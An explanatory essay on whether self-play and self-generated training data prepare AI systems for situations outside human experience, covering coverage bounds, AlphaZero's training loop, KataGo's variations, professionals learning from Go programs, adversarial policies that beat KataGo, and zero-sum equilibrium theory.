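# Can self-play and self-generated data prepare AI systems for situations beyond human experience?

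## What it means for training to cover a situation

Machine learning fits a program to examples in the hope that it will do well on similar cases. People have usually supplied the examples, such as labelled photographs, translated sentences and the recorded games of strong players. But they can't supply examples of how to act in a situation no one has faced, or of how to do a task better than anyone has done it. Training a system for these cases requires another source of examples.

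An AI system can create its own training situations, most famously through self-play, which *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) defines as training an agent against itself or earlier versions of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), counts TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from some thirty years ago, as the last comparable success before the recent ones. The recent successes began with the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero needed no expert data beyond the rules of the game, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts, and its successor AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both learned by playing against themselves and came to play better than any human.

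Self-generated data is training data that a learner or its copies produce with little or no human example. Self-play is one way to produce it, and a language model practising on programming problems it invents is another. AlphaZero's record suggests that such data can extend training to situations people haven't experienced. Whether this holds in general depends on which situations the data contains, how often they appear, and how the system handles situations the data leaves out.

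### Training and deployment

The training distribution of a system is the range of situations it encountered in training, each weighted by how often it occurred. The deployment distribution is the same thing for the situations it encounters in use. The two can differ in ordinary ways. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a program that predicts health outcomes for the general population but learns only from people affiliated with American universities, who are probably younger and have better access to care. Only the mix of patients changes, not the facts about any given patient, but a program that did well on the old mix may do badly on the new one.

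In self-play, the training distribution depends on how the current players play, so it changes as they improve. The choice of opponent therefore matters a good deal. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game in which players race to empty their hands, compared three training opponents: the current version of the learner, a pool of its earlier versions, and a fixed program with a simple heuristic. The current version worked best. The paper hypothesizes that a fixed opponent keeps steering play toward situations its heuristic favours, so the learner sees only a narrow range of situations. The pool of earlier versions offered more variety but a weaker learning signal, and performed slightly worse than the current version with limited training. The paper suggests that with longer training, the variety might make the learner more robust.

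So training opponents shape the training distribution, and whoever sits down across the board later shapes the deployment distribution. Nothing makes the two agree.

### As much Go as the rest requires

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black plays first, and White usually gets a few points added to its score in compensation. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. Another rule forbids recreating an earlier position, which prevents endless capture and recapture.

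An eye is an empty point, or a small cluster of them, that a group encloses. A group with only one eye can still be captured. The opponent fills the liberties outside, then plays into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the whole group. This fails against a group with two separate eyes, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties while the group still had one left. Players call such a group alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging whether a group will live or die many moves before the outcome is settled, and misjudging a large group generally loses the game.

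A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that programs commonly use, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points it has surrounded. Humans normally stop early and agree on which stones are dead before they count. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that games between programs are scored automatically, without this agreement, so a stone that any human would concede as dead can still prevent the empty points around it from counting for the opponent.

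### Three things that "covered" can mean

A claim that self-play covered a certain position may mean only that self-play *could* have produced it. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) counts a situation as covered if the strategy that gathered the data reaches it with a probability above zero. Self-play usually involves some randomness in the choice of moves, so this test is very easy to pass, and in Go it rules out almost nothing. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible states for Go. A training run that saw a trillion of them would have seen one in 10^160, so past the opening, practically every exact position that a program meets in use is new to it. Coverage in Go therefore has to refer to *kinds* of position, such as those with a large group that has one eye.

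A more useful claim is that self-play produced that kind of position often enough to learn from. It seems best to reserve the word "coverage", when used without a qualifier, for this sense. The need for repeated examples explains much of the enormous scale of self-play training. *Learning to Play* lists playing a very large number of games as a way to improve coverage, along with tree search (looking ahead through possible continuations before each move), which finds better and more varied positions to train on. How often is enough depends on how hard the pattern is to grasp, and there is no general figure.

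The claim that training covers a position may also mean that the program gets the position right even though training rarely or never produced anything like it. This is generalization, as when a child who has learned to add can work out 4,817 + 356 without having seen that problem before. Generalization is a property of the learned function, so researchers have to test the program on the position to establish it, and can't do so by inspecting the training games.

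It is sometimes reasonable to expect a system to handle most new situations by generalizing from its training. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of video games. The number of possible screens is astronomical, but a much smaller set of underlying game states determines what happens next, and the difficulty of covering the game scales with the number of those states. If Go positions could be reduced to a similarly small set, and the network learned that set, a few billion games might be enough. But the network groups positions by whatever features it happened to learn in training, so positions that look similar to a human may not be similar to the network, and vice versa.

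### How much damage a rare situation can do

Frequency is the only one of these notions that gives a simple mathematical bound on error. If no situation is more than C times as frequent in deployment as it was in training, then the error rate in deployment is at most C times the error rate in training.

The proof, which Pagnoni and colleagues give in a slightly more general form, takes one line. Write t(x) for the training frequency of situation x, d(x) for its deployment frequency, and ℓ(x) for the error, which is 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Since d(x) is never more than C · t(x),

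$$\text{deployment error} = \sum_x d(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \sum_x C\,t(x)\,\ell(x) = C \times \text{training error}.$$

Saying that training covers a situation assumes that the right answer for that situation is the same in training and in use. This holds for Go in one respect, since the rules fix who would win from any position under perfect play. But self-play records who won when the program played both sides. If the program plays a certain kind of position badly with either colour, the recorded results for those positions will be misleading, and more games may not help.

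The bound also requires every deployment situation to have occurred in training with positive frequency. If one did not, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. The system might still get that situation right, but only by generalizing.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Go program meets a certain pattern in one of every million training positions and misjudges half of its instances. The pattern adds 0.5 × 0.000001, or 0.00005%, to the program's training error, which is too little to notice in the average. Now suppose the program, unchanged, faces an opponent who can force the pattern in every game. If we count only the judgement that decides each game, the pattern goes from one case in a million to every case, so C is a million and the error rate is 50%.

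If this pattern were the program's only weakness, the bound would be exact, because a million times 0.00005% is 50%. If the program also made ordinary mistakes in 1% of training positions, the bound would be 1,000,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 1% against an opponent who can make some positions a million times more common, the training error would have to be below one in a hundred million. General improvement also does little for the weak spot. More training might halve the mistakes in ordinary positions, which would lower the average error, but leave the error rate on the pattern at 50%.

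A pattern that occurs once in a million positions would still appear about a thousand times in a billion training positions. A person could learn a great deal from a thousand examples, but training optimizes average performance, and the other 999,999,000 positions dominate that average. Whether a thousand examples are enough depends on the particular network and pattern, and has to be tested. The bound can't settle the question, because it only limits how large the damage can be, and a limit above 100% rules nothing out.

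### When the learner gathers its own data, and when someone else picks the situation

Reinforcement-learning theorists use a quantity closely related to C, called the concentrability coefficient, in which the deployment frequencies are those a given strategy produces. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes between a small coefficient for one strategy, which means that the data cover the situations that strategy visits, and a small coefficient for all strategies, a much stronger requirement because the data must cover the situations any strategy visits. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the data miss some of the situations the best strategy would visit, the coefficient is infinite and a learner cannot consistently improve from those data alone.

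A self-play program can generate new data by acting, though, and this is the theoretical basis for optimism about it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* drops the coverage penalty for a learner that acts in its environment, because such an agent "can create its own coverage". Xie and colleagues prove a similar result. If some distribution of data would cover well everything the strategies under consideration might visit, a learner can explore efficiently without knowing that distribution. The algorithm they analyse keeps a set of value estimates that fit the data so far and always acts on the most optimistic one, so it tries whatever might still turn out well. Its total shortfall against the best strategy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

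That is encouraging, but the theorem applies to a single learner in a fixed environment, using an algorithm designed to explore what it has not yet learned. Self-play includes some exploration, but it mostly covers situations that the system's own good moves lead to.

Training data must cover more when there is an opponent. For a single learner with fixed data, it is enough that the data cover the best strategy. Cui and Du studied the corresponding condition for two players with opposed interests, where the goal is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by switching. Data from games between two equilibrium players are not enough, as the following game shows. The numbers are payments to the first player, who wants them high while the opponent wants them low.

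| | Opponent plays b1 | Opponent plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player plays a2 | missing from the data | 0.75 |

If the missing payment is 0, the first player should choose a1 and the opponent b1, for a payment of 0.25. If it is 1, the first player should choose a2, which then guarantees at least 0.75, and the opponent's best reply is b2. The data include both equilibrium pairs, but no algorithm can tell which game it is in, however many samples of the three known cells it collects, so it will end up well short of equilibrium in at least one of the two games. To judge a2, a learner has to know what happens when the opponent answers it with b1, even if a sensible opponent never would.

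Cui and Du go on to prove that it is enough for the data to pair each side's equilibrium strategy with every strategy the other side could adopt, and that no weaker condition is enough. The second result also holds for games in which the players take turns, such as Go. Their setting is harsher than self-play because the data are fixed in advance and the learner treats each situation separately, without generalizing from one to the next. The theorem therefore does not show that AlphaZero's method must fail, but it does show that knowledge of how to answer opponents who do not play well must come from either the data or generalization.

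### Two meanings of "superhuman"

In this literature, a program is superhuman if it is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. Readers can easily take the word to mean more than that, and "the superhuman regime" can refer to two very different sets of situations.

Some situations arise only between very strong players. A hundred and fifty moves into a game, two copies of AlphaZero may reach a position that no human game would ever reach, because a human would have made a mistake long before. Self-play produces many such positions, and late in training they make up most of what it produces.

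Other situations are easy for anyone to create against a very strong player. A weak or eccentric opponent makes moves that no copy of the program would make, and the program has to find the right answers in positions that its own good play would have avoided. There may be no human examples of these positions either, perhaps simply because nobody had reason to play that way. A player doesn't need great strength to reach them and at most needs to know which positions to aim for. Wang and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, running at superhuman settings. Their program nonetheless loses to amateurs. One of the team, a Go expert, learned from its game records how to lure strong Go programs into losing a large ring-shaped group, without a computer's help.

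In Cui and Du's terms, the positions that only strong players reach arise when an equilibrium strategy plays another equilibrium strategy, and the positions that anyone can create arise when an equilibrium strategy plays any strategy. Ordinary self-play aims at the first kind. An adversary needs only one way to beat a given opponent, and *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* observes that self-play looks for the most robust solutions rather than for every such way.

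### The coverage argument

The case for expecting self-generated training to prepare systems for superhuman deployment rests on four premises.

1. Self-play yields competence in situations outside human experience.
2. What self-play produces includes what deployment will bring, even when others choose it.
3. Competence extends to situations that training rarely or never produced.
4. Real tasks allow the same kind of self-generation that games do.

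We can call this the coverage argument. AlphaZero's success bears most directly on premise 1, and is strong evidence for it. AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own games, then beat the strongest opponents it faced, so it plainly became competent in situations no human had encountered. But those wins only show how it performs in the situations that strong opponents bring about. They are compatible with almost any level of performance in other situations.

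Premise 2, which is about frequency, is the one the invented example challenges, but there is still a decent reason to believe it. A program in self-play faces an opponent that benefits from its mistakes, so a weakness that is easy to find ought to be exploited and then disappear. Wang and colleagues, who set out to break KataGo, agree that easily discovered exploits will tend to have come up in self-play already. The weaknesses that remain are hard to discover but easy to use. Self-play may run for years without finding one, but a person with a lot of computing power can find it and tell everyone else.

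Premise 3, the claim about generalization, backs up premise 2. If either held completely, the other would hardly be needed, because a program that had seen enough of everything would have little left to extrapolate, and one that extrapolated perfectly would need few games. Neither is likely to hold completely, so it matters whether they fail in the same situations. A pattern is harmless if it came up often in training or if it resembles, in the respects that count, patterns that did. Patterns are dangerous when they are rare in self-play, they are unlike what the program knows, and an opponent can bring them about. A blind spot is a class of situations that a strong system misjudges badly and that others can bring about.

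Premise 4 could be false even if the first three were true of every board game. In Go, the rules determine the consequences of every move, so a program can simulate the whole game by playing against a copy of itself. The rules also determine who won, which makes them a verifier, a procedure that checks an output without human judgement. Mathematics has something similar in programs that check formal proofs, and software has test suites. A program driving a car in traffic has no copy of the road or the other drivers, and a second car running the same program is a poor substitute for a tired human driving a van.

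## How AlphaZero trains on positions no human has played

AlphaGo Zero is the natural test of premise 1, that self-play yields competence outside human experience. *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's short announcement of the program (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), explains that earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves instead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the full method, which is nearly the same as AlphaZero's.

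### One round of training

The core of the program is a neural network with two outputs, a policy and a value. Its input is the current board position, the seven positions before it, and the colour whose turn it is. The policy gives 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value is a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win, where +1 means a certain win for the player to move. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each output, and people still refer to the policy network and the value network. Before training, the network's weights are random and neither output is useful.

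Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play through positions the search has already examined. At each position s along the way, it takes the move a with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here Q(s,a) is the average value found so far in the continuations of a, P(s,a) is the probability the policy gives to a, N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that passed through a, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for moves the policy favours and shrinks as more simulations pass through a move, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, it stops there. The network evaluates that position once, and the search averages the result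 into the Q of every move along the line, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the current position into probabilities, written π. A move with 400 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of 0.25. The program uses π to pick its move, and then the same network and search pick the other side's move in the same way. The game ends when both sides pass, one side resigns, or it reaches 722 moves, and the rules determine the winner. Each position in the game then gets a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

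Each position becomes a training example with two targets: the policy should match the search's π, and the value should match the game's z. Training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

$$\text{loss} = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where p is the policy. The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalizes a policy that puts low probability on moves the search visited often. The third discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from fitting noise in the data.

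The improved network then plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero generated 25,000 games at a time and trained on positions drawn at random from the most recent 500,000 games. A new version took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. AlphaZero, introduced two months later in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped this contest and used a single network that training updates continually. It also cut the search to 800 simulations, allowed for draws, and stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, because chess and shogi lack it.

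People gave AlphaGo Zero very little knowledge of Go. It had the rules and scoring, a network structured to match the board's grid, and training data that included rotated and mirrored copies of each position. Its designers left out the ban on filling one's own eyes, which every earlier program had included.

### Why the search improves on the network

AlphaZero's network can learn from self-play because its target move probabilities, π, come from the network and a tree search together, and the search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's policy does alone. Without the search, the network would be training on its own output, which would normally teach it nothing.

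Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, and the policy gives A 80% and B 20%. The network values the position right after A at +0.1, but the opponent has a strong reply. Every later simulation through A evaluates a position after that reply and returns −0.5. B returns +0.3 every time. The search runs ten simulations with c = 1. In the first, the two moves tie, so the search picks A because the policy favours it.

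| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move explored | Visits so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.47 | B | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | B | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.41 | B | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | A | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.41 | B | 3, 5 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 | B | 3, 6 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.39 | B | 3, 7 |

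In the seventh simulation, for instance, A has two visits with an average value of −0.2, so its score is −0.2 + 0.8 × √6 / 3 = 0.45. That is high enough for the search to try A once more, but the result is poor.

B ends up with seven of the ten visits, so π is 30% for A and 70% for B, nearly the reverse of the policy. After 1,600 simulations, A would have about 40 visits, or 2.5%. Training then pushes the policy toward these visit shares. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives B the higher probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

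Every value in this search came from the network, so the search had no independent way to judge who was winning. It helped by applying the same network to later positions, where the strong reply had already been played and its effect was easier to detect. Once the game ends, the rules determine the result and the network isn't needed. One would therefore expect the network's values to become reliable first for positions near the end of the game, then for progressively earlier ones over successive rounds of training.

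This isn't guaranteed to work for any particular position. According to Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. If the network had wrongly valued the positions after the opponent's reply at +0.5, the search would have confirmed A, and more simulations would only have added to A's share. Silver and colleagues point out that errors in individual positions tend to cancel when the search averages over many of them, whereas the traditional method in chess programs passes the largest error to the top of the search tree. But the errors don't cancel if the network makes the same mistake in all of those positions.

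Much of the finished program's strength comes from the search. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move, and at 3,055 when it played the policy's top choice without searching. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The score without search is slightly below the 3,144 of the first published AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015.

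### What the loop achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per side. It ran on 4 of Google's specialized chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

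A second run of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-built features. The match shows that doing without human games was no lasting disadvantage, but it doesn't show that human data hurt Master, since the programs differed in other ways too.

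Silver and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison. They took a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's and trained it to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted the move actually played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. Yet the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The human-trained network had a fixed target, the move a person chose, even where a better move existed. The self-play network's target was the result of a search, which got better whenever the network did. (On which network better predicts the winner of a professional game, the paper contradicts itself. The text gives the edge to the human-trained network, but the table of errors has the self-play network ahead, at 0.177 to 0.207, where lower is better.)

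AlphaZero showed that the method did not depend on anything specific to Go. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. It used 5,000 chips to generate these games. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

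In one of these tests, Silver and colleagues chose the starting positions rather than letting AlphaZero choose them. They started 100-game matches from each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. This is only mild evidence that AlphaZero plays well from positions it would not have picked, because popular openings are reasonably balanced and it had discovered all 12 and played them frequently in training.

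New positions are common in Go, even in games between people. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* that, in a database of professional games going back to 1950, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21. More interestingly, AlphaGo Zero found new *kinds* of play. It rediscovered many joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later favored variants that were previously unknown. Beginners learn almost at once about ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, so what is easy for a person is evidently a poor guide to what is easy for the network.

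### What people learned from the programs

There is good evidence that self-play produced knowledge people could use, not just peculiar habits that beat other programs.

Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo compare the chance of winning after the human's choice with the chance after its own preferred move, and used the difference to measure the quality of the human's choice. Quality changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then rose sharply. They also recorded how early in its first 60 moves each game departed from all previous games. This departure had been coming later as the number of past games grew, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

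The two changes were connected. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, professionals played novel moves more often, and those moves improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

The professionals seem to have learned something more general than a list of the programs' moves. To test whether they were only memorizing, Shin and colleagues set aside the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and these are practically impossible to memorize because the position is almost always new by then. Moves played just after an opponent had left the programs' recommended line improved as well.

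One weakness of the study is that KataGo did the grading. If professionals had picked up an error that all such programs share, it would have counted as an improvement. A before-and-after comparison also can't show by itself that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes better evidence about the cause, from a natural experiment by Shin and other co-authors. Korean professionals doing military service, who had no access to an open-source program of AlphaZero's type, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

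The evidence in chess is more direct but much smaller in scale. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero's network and find positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving such positions. Four people are too few to say how large the effect is, and solving selected positions is not the same as winning more games. But the result fits the researchers' view that AlphaZero's network may contain knowledge that humans lack but can learn.

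### Which positions the loop produces

All of this supports premise 1, at least for the positions that training like AlphaZero's produces. Those positions come from games in which the same network and search play both sides. As Trudeau and Bowling define it, the value therefore estimates the expected result if both players continue as AlphaZero currently would.

The search formula also keeps some moves out of the games altogether. A move with no visits starts with a Q of 0, so its score is just its bonus. If the policy gives such a move a probability of 0.1% and c = 1, its bonus at the end of a 1,600-simulation search is about 0.001 × √1,600 = 0.04. If the player is ahead and another move has an average value of +0.3, the search will never try the unlikely move. Its π will be 0, and training on that π will lower its probability further.

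Favoring some moves over others usually helps, since a program that searched every move equally could not look far ahead. But play narrows as the program improves. Two equal players who evaluate positions in the same way will keep to lines they both rate as good and seldom try the moves they both neglect. Trudeau and Bowling add that because every game starts from the empty board, the program reaches later positions only through its own earlier moves, and often finishes the game before it has explored much of what could happen from those positions.

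AlphaGo Zero counteracts this in two ways. First, it adds noise at the root of the search, which is the position where the program is about to move. It mixes the policy's probabilities there with random numbers, giving 75% of the weight to the policy and 25% to the random numbers, which are drawn so that most of their weight falls on a few moves. The search may then try any legal move, although it can still reject it. Second, for the first 30 moves of a training game, the program chooses its moves at random in proportion to π. After that, it always plays the move the search visited most.

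These methods produce single odd moves far more often than odd plans. Suppose, for illustration, that noise led the program to play a certain kind of unusual move once in every hundred turns. A plan that required ten such moves in a row would come up about once in 10²⁰ attempts, even if each move were harmless on its own. The designers can't just add more randomness, because the game results would then reflect weaker play and training would slow down.

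### Ways to widen self-play

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, the open-source program that Shin and colleagues used for grading. Wu mainly wanted to reduce the computation that AlphaZero's method requires. The main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

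Much of KataGo's saving in computation came from getting more information out of each game. In AlphaZero, a game yields a single result, win or loss, which doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point, so a misjudged corner produces an error in that corner. KataGo runs a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a much quicker one on the rest, so the same computing power produces more games. Later KataGo networks had far more training, which Wang and colleagues put at over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, or about 41 years.

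Along with these savings, Wu varied the games themselves.

| What varies in KataGo's self-play | How |
|---|---|
| Board size | After the first two days, half the games use the 19-by-19 board and the rest use boards from 9-by-9 to 18-by-18 |
| Points added to White's score | Usually close to 7, but spread much more widely in 5% of games |
| Handicap | In 5% of games Black gets extra moves at the start, up to three on the full board |
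| First moves | Drawn from the policy without any search, about 14 moves on average on the full board |
| Unusual openings | In 5% of games the program picks 3 to 10 moves at random early on, plays the best of them, and adjusts the score to make the game fair |
| Side branches | At 2.5% of positions the program tries an alternative move and runs a full search for the reply |

Wu also found in informal tests that noise alone could fail to turn up good moves. The search might try a good move because of the noise, give it a poor first evaluation, and then drop it. KataGo therefore guarantees such moves a minimum number of visits. In a search of 600 visits, a move with a probability of 5% after noise is guaranteed about √(2 × 0.05 × 600), or roughly 8. The program then removes these forced visits from π unless the move proved good, so that the network doesn't learn to favor moves just because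 the search was forced to try them.

The side branches come closest to training on an opponent's strange moves, but only one branch in twenty uses a completely random move, which amounts to one position in 800, and only a quarter of branches continue for another move. More importantly, the program does not play these branches out to the end. It uses the search's own estimate of who will win as the value target, so if the network misjudges that kind of position, the training data will contain the same misjudgement.

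Wu doubted that most of this variety made KataGo much stronger. He included it to give KataGo experience with other rules, handicaps and positions in which both sides have played badly, so that amateurs could use the program to analyse their games. He expected those games to contain positions that strong self-play would never produce, and he added some of them to the training distribution by hand.

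Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, changes AlphaZero's training by starting many games from positions chosen at random from an archive of earlier positions. In one version the archive contains positions from past games, and in another it also contains positions that the search examined but the players never reached. These games are shorter, so the program gets more results from the same amount of computation, and it explores late positions as thoroughly as early ones. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero and beat it head to head. It also learned faster than a version that chose positions the way KataGo does.

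Both games are much smaller than full-size Go, and the archive still consists of positions that the program reached or considered. It gives the program more practice on positions similar to those in its own play, but it cannot supply a kind of position that appears in neither the games nor the searches. Somebody has to know which positions are missing and add them, as KataGo's developers did when they added starting positions to counter the attack on ring-shaped groups.

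### How far ahead of humans

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating of 5,185 with a human record of under 3,900 and concludes that humans would lose every match. But the two ratings come from different pools of games, and ratings based on games between related programs tend to be inflated. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against humans in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

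A handicap match measures the lead more directly. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily valued at about 18 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, reportedly enough to weigh 26,000 variations, and the first game had a five-hour time limit. Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that three stones would give him the advantage, Son Min-ho reported in the same newspaper. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points to the end.

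In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unconventional approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin judged it a mistake of about one point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. He later lost a fight along the lower side of the board and resigned after 245 moves, with KataGo 28.8 points ahead by the computer's estimate.

The second game suited Shin better. KataGo opened with a very long joseki, one that programs have introduced since AlphaGo, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. That settled a quarter of the board early and left less room for complications. He then departed from his plan, cut a large white group in two at move 102, won the fight, and won the game by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and according to The Korea Times, his estimated chance of winning it never fell below 95%.

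According to these reports, Shin won with accurate openings, careful defence of his territory and one well-timed attack, and none describes him as exploiting a blind spot. The match is therefore evidence of the gap between KataGo and the best human in ordinary play, which seems to be about two stones under these conditions. Before the match, many experts would have counted a single win as a success for Shin, and some analysts thought a human might need six stones. Three games are a small sample, though, and Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

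The margin also depends on how strong the human players are, and they have been learning from the programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human if players had not spent ten years training with AI.

Shin thought that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Wu had tried to improve KataGo's handicap play by rewarding it for the size of the score as well as for winning, so that closing the gap is rewarded even when the game looks lost. But if Shin is right, the way KataGo learned to estimate values may still contribute to the weakness. A strong human who gives a weaker player two stones usually catches up by making the game complicated and waiting for mistakes. KataGo trained against itself, and it seldom makes the mistakes a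 human would, so self-play did little to teach it to wait for them.

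## Why self-play might be expected to withstand any opponent

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by playing well with a head start. An opponent who may play in any way, however odd, to find a weakness is a harder test of premise 2 of the coverage argument. There is a respectable theoretical reason to think self-play could pass this test. In a game between two players with opposed interests, some strategy is safe against every opponent, and certain idealized forms of self-play lead to it.

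### A strategy that no opponent can beat

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy gives a move, or probabilities for several moves, in every situation a player might face. If the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y, the first player's average payoff is u(x, y) and the second's is −u(x, y). A best response to y is a strategy x that maximizes u(x, y), though it may do badly against every other strategy.

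The value of the game, v, is the most that the first player can guarantee:

$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

In the first expression, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. In the second, the opponent commits first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two expressions are equal in any finite game if the players may randomize, so going second gives no advantage.

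A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (x\*, y\*) that are best responses to each other, so that for every x and y

$$u(x,y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*,y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*,y).$$

In a zero-sum game the middle term equals v, and the right-hand inequality is the guarantee that premise 2 would need. A first player who uses x\* gets at least v against every y, without knowing anything about the opponent, and the opponent cannot gain by departing from y\*. However, x\* is not guaranteed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third, which only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

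Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. For a program that uses x when it moves first and y when it moves second, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{\max_{x'} u(x',y) \;-\; \min_{y'} u(x,y')}{2}.$$

Exploitability is the average payoff of the most damaging possible opponent, who takes each side half the time. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 0 means no opponent can do better than break even, and 1 means some opponent wins every game.

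### Answering the latest opponent, or all of them

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor every time, so training seems to make steady progress, but the fourth version is the same as the first.

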